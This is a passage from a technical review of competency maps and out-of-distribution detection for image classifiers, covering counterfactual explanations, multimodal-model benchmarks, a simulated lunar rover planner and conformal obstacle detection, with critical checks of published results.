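This shows that modelling familiar data better doesn't always improve detection. But the lunar results are strong evidence that reconstruction can work when the familiar scenes are simple and the new objects stand out. The weaker results in the park are closer to what we'd expect from the critique.

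Li and colleagues also tested whether adding a class for everything else would help. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The logistic regression in Pohland and Tomlin's distance-based score may have the same weakness.

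*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some apparent failures come from badly built tests. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class was memos, which the network had seen in training. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Balachandran presents this as a complement to the critique, and most of the other results support it. In 19 correctly built tests, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class separated it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such examples matched that performance. The network's response usually contained the information needed to separate the class, but the detectors couldn't isolate the relevant part.

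### Objects that look unlike what the classifier examines

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors usually find a new object more easily when its colour resembles the part of the image that an image classifier needs for its task. The effect is similar to the result of a well-known psychology experiment, in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

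Anthony and colleagues labelled unfamiliar objects by colour in 11,355 images from three public datasets and tested 40 detection methods. Their main example is a network that classifies skin lesions, which are reddish, as benign or malignant. The unfamiliar objects are ink marks and colour charts, which were absent from the training images. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

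They also tried to rule out other explanations. They recoloured the charts in the photographs to be either similar to a lesion or unlike it, and most methods still did worse when the same chart was in the unlike colour. In another experiment, they placed small squares on chest X-rays and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones when the heart was bright, and dark squares more easily after they darkened the hearts and retrained the networks.

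From similar to dissimilar colours, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on the classifier's features, but by only 1.5 points for methods based on its confidence. Anthony and colleagues found that colour differences tended to lie along directions in which the training features already varied widely, so even a big change in colour added little to the Mahalanobis distance. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap for several methods. Varying the colours of the training images helped some methods and harmed others.

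The undetected objects can do real damage. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

This need not conflict with the results in the park, where gravel escaped detection because it resembles familiar dirt in both colour and texture. An ink mark, by contrast, has an unfamiliar shape whatever its colour, and the colour seems to affect how much that shape changes a detector's score.

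Anthony and colleagues tested scores for whole images, not maps. However, competency gradients differentiate a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, so they could easily have the same bias. That bias could explain why the gradients missed dark lunar structures, although those structures also look like familiar shadows. Rendering them in several colours would help distinguish the two explanations.

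Reconstruction may be less affected. Only one of the 40 methods showed no fall in any of the three tests on skin images, and it measured how well a separate diffusion model could reconstruct the image. But Pohland and Tomlin's autoencoder works partly from the classifier's features, so it may be less independent of the classifier.

### Less stable maps when the model is uncertain

A map is also hard to trust if it changes a lot when the image changes slightly. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) found that explanations of predictions become less stable as the model's epistemic uncertainty rises.

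Most of the researchers' evidence comes from tables of data about wine, beans and rice. They divided the cases into groups with low, medium and high uncertainty, added the same amounts of noise to each group, and measured how much the ranking of the features changed. The rankings changed least in the low group, slightly more in the medium group and much more in the high group. In another test, they removed the features that the explanations ranked highest. The predictions changed much less for highly uncertain cases, which suggests that the explanations for those cases had often picked out the wrong features.

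The evidence from images is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues added seven levels of noise, starting from none, to 100 photographs of tomato leaves. As the noise increased, average uncertainty rose and the saliency maps became less similar to the originals, so uncertainty and similarity had a perfect rank correlation of −1.0. But this correlation is based on only seven pairs of averages, and we would expect more noise to increase uncertainty and change the maps even if neither affected the other. It doesn't show that, at a given noise level, the photographs the model is more uncertain about have less stable maps, although the paper's examples suggest they do.

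One suggestion is to use uncertainty to decide which explanations to produce. For the bean data, leaving out the most uncertain half of the cases raised the average agreement between rankings from 0.82 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. This rule makes sense for explaining predictions, but it would leave out the cases where a competency map is most useful.

Nobody seems to have tested whether competency maps have the same weakness. Gradients may be vulnerable, because two of the unstable methods in the image experiment also rely on derivatives of the network's output. A simple check would be to add slight noise to the lunar images and compare the maps before and after, separately for images with high and low competency scores.

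## Low competency that no single region causes

If the rover's camera overexposes a frame, the competency score can drop even though the scene contains nothing new. Every part of the image is too bright, so no region is much more responsible than any other. A region map still ranks the segments, and an operator will probably mistake the highest-ranked one for the cause.

For perturbation, suppose again that the in-distribution probability is a logistic function of an underlying score v. Overexposure has lowered v from 3 to −9, and each of the 40 segments accounts for about 0.3 of the drop. Correcting one segment barely raises the probability, from 0.00012 to 0.00017. But if the software scales the map's colours to run from the lowest dependency score to the highest, a segment that accounts for 0.4 instead of 0.3 gets the strongest colour.

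A regional competency map is less misleading because its scale is fixed. Random noise with a variance of 0.02 adds about 0.02 to the squared error of every segment, since no network can predict noise. If the network's fill stays the same, the loss for sky rises from 0.002 to 0.022 and the loss for rocks from 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the map should then correctly show low competency, although the rocks still look worst. Overexposure is harder to detect because the network fills each gap from surroundings as bright as the missing segment, so the error may stay small.

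### How PaRCE responds to altered images

A score for the whole image can still show that something is wrong when no single region is the cause. Pohland and Tomlin varied seven properties of ordinary lunar, speed limit and park images and measured the classifiers' accuracy at 21 settings of each property. Blurring and sharpening often made little difference, so they dropped those two and kept brightness, contrast, colour saturation, noise and pixelation. On the lunar images, they multiplied brightness by 0.5 to 3, contrast by 0.25 to 4 and saturation by 0 to 25.

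They then grouped the alterations by the accuracy that remained, as high (90% or more), medium (50 to 90%) or low (below 50%). The table compares PaRCE's AUROC with the best AUROC among the other eleven methods.

| Groups compared | Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low | PaRCE | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Best other | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| High and medium | PaRCE | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
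| | Best other | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Medium and low | PaRCE | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Best other | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

PaRCE is clearly the best at separating harmless alterations from harmful ones, but its false positive rates look bad. When it catches 95% of the images in the low group, it also flags 74% of the high group for the lunar images, 68% for the sign images, and 77% for the park images.

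These rates are not as bad as they seem, because the images are grouped by setting, not by whether the classifier labels them correctly. If the classifier is right about 95% of the images in the high group and 40% in the low group, an oracle that gave 1 to every correctly labelled image and 0 to every other would have an AUROC of only 0.78. It would also have to flag every image to catch 95% of the low group. With those accuracies, an AUROC of 0.83 would mean that PaRCE gives low scores to some altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.

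Some of the park figures also contradict each other. Ensembles have a KS distance of 0.76 between the high and low groups but an AUROC of only 0.70, and AUROC can't be lower than the KS distance. By KS distance, PaRCE still separates high from low best (0.88), but k-NN separates medium from low much better than PaRCE does (0.67 against 0.37).

### Generating an image the model is competent on

A low PaRCE score doesn't show which property has changed. In 2025 Pohland and Tomlin tried to identify the property with a counterfactual image, one that resembles the original but has a competency score above a chosen threshold. If the original is overexposed, the counterfactual should show the same scene in normal light. They believed they were the first to explain low confidence with counterfactual images, although CLUE had done much the same for a classifier's uncertainty.

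Let X be the original image, X′ the counterfactual and C the PaRCE score. Let g and h be the encoder and decoder of PaRCE's autoencoder, and z the latent vector of the original. The distance d measures how much has changed, and γ sets how heavily a change counts against the result. Pohland and Tomlin compared five methods:

- Image gradient descent adjusts the pixels to minimise −C(X′) + γ d(X, X′). The distance is LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look to a person.
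- Feature gradient descent also adjusts the pixels, but minimises −C(X′) + γ d(f(X), f(X′)), where f gives the classifier's feature vector. The distance depends on the angle between the two vectors.
- Autoencoder reconstruction passes the image through the autoencoder once, so X′ = h(g(X)).
- Latent gradient descent starts from z = g(X) and adjusts the latent vector to minimise −C(h(z′)) + γ d(z, z′). The counterfactual is h(z′).
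- Latent nearest neighbour searches the calibration images for the one whose latent vector is closest to z, and decodes that vector.

All three descent methods stop once the score passes the threshold or they run out of steps. An image that barely passes may still be partly overexposed, and Pohland and Tomlin list the stopping rule among the things to improve. The rule also makes latent gradient descent close to plain reconstruction, because the search starts from the reconstructed image and has little left to do if that image already passes. A system could save time by reconstructing first and searching only if the reconstruction doesn't pass.

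### The test on images with known causes

Pohland and Tomlin collected 600 low-competency images for the lunar set and 600 for the speed limit signs, with 100 in each set for each of six causes. One cause was the same unfamiliar content as in the earlier tests. For each of the other five, they took high-competency images and altered one of the properties above.

In the table, success is the share of counterfactuals that passed the threshold, and change is the LPIPS distance from the original.

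| Method | Lunar: success | Lunar: change | Lunar: time (s) | Signs: success | Signs: change | Signs: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | 80.00% | 0.02 | 1.19 | 98.33% | 0.01 | 2.89 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.33% | 0.13 | 3.16 | 95.83% | 0.02 | 5.40 |
| Reconstruction | 88.67% | 0.59 | 0.005 | 74.67% | 0.49 | 0.014 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.33% | 0.59 | 1.05 | 100.00% | 0.47 | 4.27 |
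| Latent nearest neighbour | 99.50% | 0.60 | 0.007 | 91.33% | 0.53 | 0.016 |

Latent gradient descent is the most reliable across both sets. The nearest neighbour method does slightly better on the lunar images but fails on about one sign in eleven.

Image gradient descent and feature gradient descent both usually raised the competency score without correcting the cause, and both sometimes left artefacts. On the signs, image gradient descent moved the classifier's features about as far as rebuilding the whole image did. The cosine similarities between old and new features were 0.54 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction. A tiny change to the pixels with a large effect inside the network is typical of adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.

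The three autoencoder methods produced much more realistic images, but the test is biased towards them because they use the same autoencoder that PaRCE uses to measure familiarity. Pohland and Tomlin also measured realism by comparing the counterfactuals with the calibration images. The nearest neighbour method decodes the latent vectors of those images, so it was almost certain to score well.

A counterfactual can pass the threshold without correcting what caused the low competency. Pohland and Tomlin report that the autoencoder methods often removed the astronaut, restored normal brightness or cleaned up the noise, but they support this with example pictures and give no success rate for each cause. They could measure these rates, because they made 500 of the 600 images in each set by altering clean originals. A good counterfactual for an overexposed image, for example, should be close to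 the original.

Another weakness of the nearest neighbour method is that it shows a different scene. An operator comparing an overexposed crater with a different crater in normal light has to ignore every difference in the rocks. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) suggest in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* that real training images can still help. Their system shows the closest training images from the predicted class and from every other class. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled 3. The 8 was closer to the training examples of 2 than to those of 3, and didn't look much like either. A person can use such a display to tell a new class from an odd example of a known one, though Stoica and colleagues have shown this only in case studies.

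### Subtracting one image from the other

When the cause is local, comparing the original image with its counterfactual can also show where the cause is. If the autoencoder replaces an astronaut with ground and keeps the rest of the scene, subtracting the counterfactual from the original leaves her outline. If it changes the 2 on a 20 km/h sign to a 3, only the strokes that differ between the two digits remain. This would be more precise than marking the whole digit, although it would score worse against the hand-drawn labels.

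An overexposed image would differ from its counterfactual everywhere, so we should first remove whatever change applies to the whole frame. We can do this by fitting a straight line

x = a + b x′

to the brightness x of each pixel in the original and its brightness x′ in the counterfactual, using a fitting method that ignores outliers. The pattern of a, b and the leftover differences then depends on the cause.

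| Cause | b | a | Leftover differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness doubled | 2 | 0 | Small everywhere |
| Contrast doubled around a mean of 0.4 | 2 | −0.4 | Small everywhere |
| Noise | 1 | 0 | Similar everywhere |
| Pixelation | 1 | 0 | Along edges throughout the image |
| Astronaut | 1 | 0 | Large where she stands |

These are ideal values. Pixels that are already pure white can't get brighter, so strong overexposure bends the line. Autoencoders also blur fine texture, which leaves differences on familiar rocks. Subtracting the average difference for similar ordinary images would reduce that problem. The method needs a counterfactual whose pixels line up with the original, which rules out the nearest neighbour. Pohland and Tomlin put the two images side by side but didn't report subtracting them, so nobody knows how well this works in practice.

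### Explaining the difference in words

Pohland and Tomlin gave the pairs to LLaMA 3.2, a multimodal language model with 11 billion parameters. In the prompt, they described the training set and the competency estimator, then asked for one sentence on which image properties might have reduced the classifier's confidence. They ran the model with the original image alone and with a counterfactual beside it, and judged by hand whether each answer named the true cause. The ranges below cover the three autoencoder methods.

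| Cause | Lunar: original only | Lunar: with counterfactual | Signs: original only | Signs: with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 19% | 35–37% | 19% | 29–31% |

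LLaMA's 19% score from the original image alone is barely evidence of any ability, because a program that always answered "pixelated" would score 17%. LLaMA seems to have given that answer nearly every time. In the published examples, it described both an overexposed sign and a noisy one as pixelated.

Pohland and Tomlin conclude that counterfactuals greatly improve the explanations, but noise accounts for about two thirds of the net gain on the lunar images and nine tenths on the signs. For brightness, contrast and saturation, the causes that a region map handles worst, about 80% or more of the answers were still wrong. Some had the cause backwards. For example, LLaMA described one sign with too much contrast as having too little. It also attributed the low score of an oversaturated lunar image to a blue object that wasn't there.

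LLaMA failed on the 20 km/h signs even though the prompt listed the seven speed limits in the training set. It only had to read the sign and compare it with the list, which didn't include 20. The counterfactual often changed the digit to a familiar one, but this didn't help.

Pohland and Tomlin fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,000 more images from each set, 500 per cause, each with a stock sentence such as "The original image is over-saturated." Fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 96% and 98% on the lunar images and between 99.5% and 100% on the signs, with or without a counterfactual. Training on these sentences turns an open question into a choice among six known answers, for which an ordinary image classifier would probably be enough. The fine-tuned model has also seen hundreds of images with astronauts or structures, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar cause,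 such as dust on the lens. Adding a counterfactual lowered its accuracy on lunar brightness from 90% to between 81% and 84%.

### Newer multimodal models

LLaMA 3.2 dates from 2024, and newer models have long surpassed it. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with one of them, but some tests from 2026 are similar. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models with multiple-choice questions about faults in satellite images, such as noise, blur and cloud. Some questions came with one image and others with a pair, often a clean and a degraded view of the same place, which is much like adding a counterfactual.

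| | One image | Two images | One image, combined faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 (11B) | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 81% | 41% |
| People | 90% | 89% | 90% |

On questions about the type of fault, GPT-5.4 scored 60% with one image and 80% with two, while LLaMA fell from 42% to 33%. The questions weren't identical, but this suggests that LLaMA was a poor choice for judging whether counterfactuals are useful. A current model would probably gain more from counterfactuals.

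The last column shows that both of the newer models did worse than LLaMA when an image had several faults at once. Pohland and Tomlin altered one property at a time, but a camera in poor light can easily produce an image that is both dark and noisy.

Zhong and colleagues also had the models write free-form descriptions, and found that these often sounded confident but named the wrong fault or misjudged its severity. Gemini was an exception on pairs of images, with a correctness score of 1.49 out of 2, about the same as the human score of 1.45.

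Even recent models find it hard to identify a distortion without a second image. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on choosing the type and severity of a distortion from four options. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 62% of the time and GPT-5.4 52%, while the majority vote of three people was right 66% of the time. Changes in brightness and contrast were among the hardest for the models to identify, as they were for LLaMA. GPT-5.4 was right 38% of the time on the mildest distortions and 73% on the strongest, and alterations that make a classifier incompetent are likely to be nearer the strong end.

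Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. It lowered accuracy in four of the five pairs of models that Goyal and colleagues compared, and *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports that it often lowers accuracy on visual illusions and anomalies. Specialised models aren't necessarily better. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that some models built to judge image quality identified the type of distortion correctly only 9% of the time.

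The closest tests of explaining local anomalies come from factory inspection. The MMAD benchmark includes describing and analysing defects, and *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses it with one normal image as a reference. Locating defects remains difficult, and *MMR-AD* (2026) gives examples in which a model reasons correctly about a defect but draws an imprecise box around it. *Reasoning-Driven Anomaly Detection and Localization with Image-Level Supervision* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is to build a map of the anomaly's location from the model's attention to the image as it describes the anomaly. An operator would then get a description and a location from the same process.

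### Checking for a global cause first

A system doesn't need a language model to notice that an image is too bright. It can measure average brightness, contrast, saturation and noise directly and compare them with their usual ranges in the training images. An unusual value isn't proof, since an astronaut in a white suit standing close to the camera would also raise the average. We can test the suspicion with the competency score:

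1. Correct each property that is out of range, for example by darkening the image, and recompute the score.
2. If the score recovers, report that property as the cause.
3. If it doesn't, make a region map of the corrected image.
4. If nearly every segment on the map has low competency, report an unknown global cause. Otherwise, show the map.

Computing a PaRCE score takes 0.027 seconds on the lunar images, so testing five corrections would take about 0.14 seconds, plus the time to make the corrections. Making the map from the corrected image also helps when an overexposed frame contains an astronaut, because the brightness no longer hides the astronaut's effect on the score. Pohland and Tomlin suggest correcting brightness to improve the classifier's prediction, and the same step can also help diagnose low competency.

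The procedure can miss a global cause that no correction repairs. Darkening an overexposed image doesn't restore detail that the camera recorded as pure white, so the score may stay low even though brightness was the problem. The procedure can also mistake a large unfamiliar region for a global cause. If most of a park image is unfamiliar, its map might look much like the map of a noisy image.

Some causes fit neither category. Glare, for example, may overexpose only the left half of a frame. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) treats noise, overexposure and wrong saturation as faults with their own areas within a photograph. The general multimodal models it tested located those areas poorly. InternVL3.5-14B had an average precision of about 0.18, where 1 is perfect. For glare, a system would need to measure brightness separately in each part of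 the image and report both the property and the place.

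## What a decision-making system needs from the map

An operator can interpret a competency map using common sense, but a planner needs numbers that it can compare with a threshold and match to locations on the ground. Pohland and Tomlin built such a planner for their simulated lunar rover and compared it with five other controllers in 300 trials.

### How the lunar planner chooses a path

The rover drives at up to 0.8 metres per second. Each time it plans, it goes through six steps:

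1. Sample 128 sequences of speed and steering commands, each lasting six seconds, and predict the path that each would produce.
2. Remove any path that leaves the camera's view.
3. Project the remaining paths onto the image, and look up the regional competency of the space the rover would occupy at each tenth of a second.
4. Give each path the lowest competency found anywhere along it.
5. Discard every path whose minimum is below 0.8.
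6. Follow the remaining path with the lowest cost. If no path remains, back up for a second and turn for a second.

The cost depends only on how a path ends. If θ is the angle in radians between the rover's final heading and the direction of the goal, and Δx and Δy are the remaining distances in metres along the two axes of the ground plan, then

cost = 3θ² + |Δx| + 1.5|Δy|

Suppose the goal is 10 metres straight ahead. At full speed, a straight path ends 5.2 metres short of it, for a cost of 5.2. A curved path might end 5.8 metres short, 1.2 metres to the side and 0.3 radians off course, for a cost of 5.8 + 1.8 + 0.27, or 7.87. The planner would normally take the lower-cost straight path. If that path crosses an astronaut with a regional competency of 0.05, the planner discards it and takes the curved path.

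The path cost has no term for terrain, so a path over a crater's edge is penalized no more than one over smooth ground, even though the classifier learned to tell them apart. The competency map doesn't rule out the crater path either, because craters are familiar to the classifier. A competency map can only mark what is unfamiliar, so a complete system would also have to use the classifier's labels.

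### The navigation experiment

Each controller attempted each of five tasks ten times: driving from one side of an astronaut to the other, from behind her to her front, up to a habitat, around two sets of ladders, and between them. Some controllers respond to low competency by backing up and turning, and others by choosing a different path. A trial counted as a success if the rover reached its goal in time, even if it hit something on the way.

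| Information used | Response | Success (summary) | Collisions (summary) | Success (by task) | Collisions (by task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Whole-image score | Turn | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Regional map | Turn | 90% | 10% | 84% | 8% |
| Regional map | Choose path | 88% | 8% | 92% | 16% |
| Both | Turn | 88% | 2% | 76% | 10% |
| Both | Choose path | 100% | 4% | 92% | 14% |

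With no competency information, the rover hit something in 70% of trials. With only the whole-image score, it rarely hit anything but ran out of time in 90% of trials. The rover can turn only about 23 degrees in a second, so an astronaut ahead may still be in view afterwards. If she isn't, the rover heads for its goal and soon sees her again. It failed all ten attempts to reach the habitat, which fills more of the image as the rover approaches.

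The regional map removes most of this conflict between safety and progress. In the summary figures, choosing a path with the map alone gave 88% success and 8% collisions, and using both signals gave 100% success and 4% collisions.

However, the last two columns of the summary, which average the five tasks, don't match Pohland and Tomlin's separate results for those tasks. They match for the first two controllers but not for the four that use the map. Pohland and Tomlin's discussion fits the separate results better. They call turning highly ineffective for driving between the ladders, and in the separate results the controller that turns using both signals failed that task all ten times. Failing one of the five tasks every time limits its overall success rate to 80%, but the summary gives 88%. Perhaps they reran these four controllers and updated only some of the tables.

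If the separate results are right, the controller that appeared best collided in 14% of trials instead of 4%, and adding the whole-image score to path choice brought no extra successes. There is also no obvious reason why adding the score should prevent collisions, because the planner that uses both signals checks the map only when the whole-image score is low. For a given image, it therefore never discards a path that the map-only planner would keep. Its main advantage should be ignoring false alarms on the map when the whole image looks familiar.

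With 50 trials per controller, small differences mean little. Two collisions in 50 trials are compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.5% to 14%, and seven with about 6% to 27%. The range for the rover without competency information is 55% to 82%, so the improvement over that controller is real whichever figures are correct.

That controller is a weak baseline, though, because it chooses paths only by their progress and heading and has no way to avoid obstacles. Pohland and Tomlin argue that depth-based navigation is insufficient in complex terrain, but a depth sensor should detect an astronaut standing on open ground. The experiment shows that a competency map can serve as an obstacle detector, but not that it adds anything to an ordinary one. All the trials also took place in simulation, without lunar dust or the faults of a real camera.

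### What the map has to provide

The map's most serious misses are those that could cause a collision. Failing to mark part of a habitat's roof doesn't endanger the rover, but if the map fails to mark a ladder's rail, the rover may drive into it. Missing the rail would have little effect on an average true positive rate because the rail covers so few pixels. In the separate results, the four map-based controllers had collisions in 24 trials, 22 of them in the ladder tasks. Ladders are thin, so the segmentation algorithm may merge them with the background. Instead of counting pixels, a more useful test would count the objects that the map still hasn't marked when the rover reaches its stopping distance.

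The ladders may also have caused trouble by leaving the camera's view. The rover's front camera covers only a narrow area, and the planner has no memory, so it ignores a ladder beside the rover when making the next plan. Pohland and Tomlin name this as one cause of collisions. Backing up is risky for the same reason, which might explain why both collisions that occurred using the whole-image score happened between the ladders. The planner could store low-competency regions on a ground map as the rover moves. A ladder's region could stay on the map indefinitely, but an astronaut walking at one metre per second could be anywhere within five metres of her last position after five seconds, so her region would have to grow with time or the rover would have to look again.

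The boundaries of the marked regions have to be tight enough to leave usable gaps. Between the ladders, the two controllers that choose a path succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, while the two that turn away from nearby low-competency regions succeeded in five. The path-choosing controllers would lose this advantage if the marked regions covered the gap. Scattered false alarms can also block a route. If a map wrongly marks 5% of familiar segments, and a path crosses ten segments whose errors are independent, the planner will discard 40% of the clear paths. With 128 candidates, enough clear paths usually remain on open ground, but not in a narrow passage.

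The planner must also know the location that each pixel shows. On flat ground, a camera one metre high sees a point four metres away at about 14 degrees below the horizon. If the ground there rises by 25 centimetres, the same pixel shows a point only three metres away. A planner that assumed flat ground would place an astronaut's boots a metre too far from the rover. A planner could also wrongly treat a path beneath a low antenna as clear if it checked only the pixels showing the ground that the wheels will cross.

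The map must also be computed quickly, because the scene changes in the meantime. In the navigation paper's comparison with anomaly localisation methods, Pohland and Tomlin's regional map took about 0.42 seconds per image. The rover could travel up to 33 centimetres in that time. The whole-image score takes only 0.03 seconds, so a system can compute it first and make the map only when the score is low.

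Sometimes no particular region causes the low competency, and the map should show this. If an overexposed frame has a low whole-image score but high competency in every segment, the planner that uses both signals keeps all its paths and continues driving normally. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that their approach assumes a particular part of the image causes the low competency. The planner needs a separate response when the two signals conflict in this way, such as slowing down, correcting the brightness or asking an operator.

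Finally, a threshold of 0.8 is useful only if the scale is the same for every image. Otherwise, the rover might avoid ordinary rocks on an otherwise empty moon. To choose the threshold from an acceptable level of risk, an engineer also needs a calibrated scale, on which a score of 0.8 corresponds to a known error rate.

### A path's lowest score is not its chance of being safe

Pohland and Tomlin say their planner keeps the probability of error below a limit that the user sets. Suppose a region's competency is the probability that the rover can cross it safely. A path through five regions that each score 0.9 has a minimum of 0.9, so the planner keeps it. But the rover has to cross all five, and if their risks are independent, the probability that it does so safely is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

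The independence assumption isn't essential to the problem. For any regions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all safe) ≤ min pᵢ

The lower limit applies when no two regions can be unsafe at once, and the upper limit applies when the other regions are unsafe only if the worst region is also unsafe. For the five regions, the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The planner therefore uses the most optimistic value that the regional scores allow.

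The planner could subtract each region's score from 1, add up the results, and discard the path if the total exceeded 0.2. This would guarantee that any path it kept was safe with probability at least 0.8, however the regions' risks depended on each other. Five equally risky regions would then each need a score of at least 0.96. Risk also accumulates over a journey. If ten successive paths are each safe with probability 0.98 and their risks are independent, the whole journey is safe with a probability of only 0.82.

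The choice of rule may rarely matter on the lunar images, because most familiar regions score close to 1 and most unfamiliar ones close to 0. A path across an astronaut, for example, fails under either rule. The choice would matter more in a cluttered place like the park, where a long path could cross many regions with intermediate scores.

A better formula still wouldn't make the planner's claim correct, because the regional score measures familiarity rather than danger. A fresh footprint may be harmless even though it is unfamiliar, and a steep crater edge can be dangerous however familiar it is. Estimating the probability of collision from the score would require knowing how often regions with a given score contain something the rover would hit. Pohland and Tomlin also used only one threshold in these trials. Repeating the trials with several thresholds would show whether the collision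 rate stayed below the intended limit each time.

### A statistical guarantee for obstacle detection

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, has to cross a room without hitting any chairs. It uses an existing neural network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects, and the boxes are sometimes too small or in the wrong place. The method enlarges every box by a fixed amount, chosen so that, with a stated probability, the boxes cover all the visible chairs in a new room.

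To find this amount, they use conformal prediction, a way to get a guarantee for a new case from its likely rank among earlier ones:

1. Collect 400 simulated rooms with known chair positions.
2. In each room, run the detector from the positions that the planner might use, 2,000 in all.
3. Find the smallest enlargement that would cover every visible chair from every position.
4. Sort the 400 results and choose one near the top as the enlargement for new rooms.

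If a new room comes from the same source as the 400, the enlargement it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. So the 341st smallest of the 400 values is enough with probability at least 341/401, or 85%. Dixit and colleagues use a somewhat stricter rank so that they can be 99% confident the 85% holds for the 400 rooms they drew. For the real robot, this gave an enlargement of 0.73 metres on each side.

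The main idea is to require the boxes to be right from every position. If an engineer calibrated them on images from the robot's usual routes, the larger boxes would change those routes, and the robot would see chairs from positions that the calibration hardly covered. When the researchers averaged errors over positions instead, they calculated an enlargement of only two centimetres. In 30 real rooms, the robot with these smaller boxes mistook occupied space for free space in all of them and hit a chair in half. With the full enlargement, it stayed safe in 90% of the rooms.

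This result is consistent with the promised 85%, but 30 rooms are too few to confirm it. A system that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do at least this well in about one in eight such tests. The simulated tests are stronger evidence. Across 100 new rooms, the share with a missed obstacle stayed below the chosen limit at every setting the researchers tried.

Enlarging each box by 0.73 metres would leave little room to move if the robot relied on a single view. It therefore keeps a map of the room and treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it. Free space can only grow, so the robot soon finds its way through gaps. The map gives the robot the memory that the lunar rover lacks, but the rule is safe only because the guarantee covers every position at once. With an ordinary competency map, a single image that failed to mark the astronaut would make the robot treat her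 position as free permanently. The rule would also fail if she moved, and the method assumes that all obstacles stand still.

In simulation, looser boxes made the robot less useful without making it safer. The researchers tried three ways of dividing their simulated rooms between retraining the detector and calibrating it. The best division enlarged the boxes by 0.64 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. The worst enlarged them by 0.93 metres, and the robot reached its goal in 76%. It had no collisions in either case.

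The method mainly needs several hundred scenes that resemble the places where the robot will work and have known obstacle positions. It also needs a detector that responds to the obstacle, because if the detector ignores an astronaut, there is no box to enlarge. A familiarity map needs only ordinary training images and is meant for objects that nobody anticipated, but it comes with no guarantee. The journal version, *Perceive with confidence*, appeared in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2025.

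The two approaches could be combined. Dixit and colleagues say their calibration works for any detector with a single number that enlarges the occupied area as it increases. The competency threshold is such a number, since raising it can only mark more of the image. Researchers could place unfamiliar objects in several hundred simulated lunar scenes, find the threshold each scene needs for the map to cover its objects from every position, and choose one that ranks high among them. If each scene contained a different kind of object, the guarantee would extend to new kinds from the same collection, but not to objects unlike anything in it. The threshold might also be so strict that no paths remained.

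### Learning where perception goes wrong

A robot can also learn from its mistakes through *introspective perception*, which trains a second model to predict the perception model's errors from raw sensor data. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argues that this works better than relying on a classifier's own uncertainty. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) extends the method to predict how large the errors are likely to be, not just whether perception will fail.

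The second model needs many examples of errors, which Rabiee and Biswas collect without human labels in two ways. If a few robots in a fleet carry accurate laser scanners, their measurements can reveal errors in the depth estimated from camera images. A robot can also check an early estimate against a later one. For example, if it estimates that a wall is six metres away, then moves closer and finds that the distance was five, it records an error of one metre for the first image.

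This kind of training can reveal faults that a familiarity map can't. A blank white wall may appear in thousands of training images, so a familiarity map would score it highly. But a stereo camera still has trouble judging the distance to the wall, which has no details to match between the camera's two views, and an introspective model would learn to predict errors there. An astronaut is unfamiliar, but if the camera measures her distance accurately, a model of depth errors doesn't need to mark her.

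The method depends on having a more accurate reference to compare perception with. Engineers can check a distance against a laser scanner, but it's harder to check a label such as "bumpy ground" that way. The second model can also fail on scenes unlike those in its training data, although continual training makes such scenes rarer. Engineers have to retrain it whenever they change the perception model, but Rabiee and Biswas expect small updates to need only fine-tuning.

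*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) takes the further step that the lunar planner leaves out, from a perception error to a failed task. Serious navigation failures are too rare for a network to learn them directly from images, so the method splits the problem in two:

p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | image) dφ

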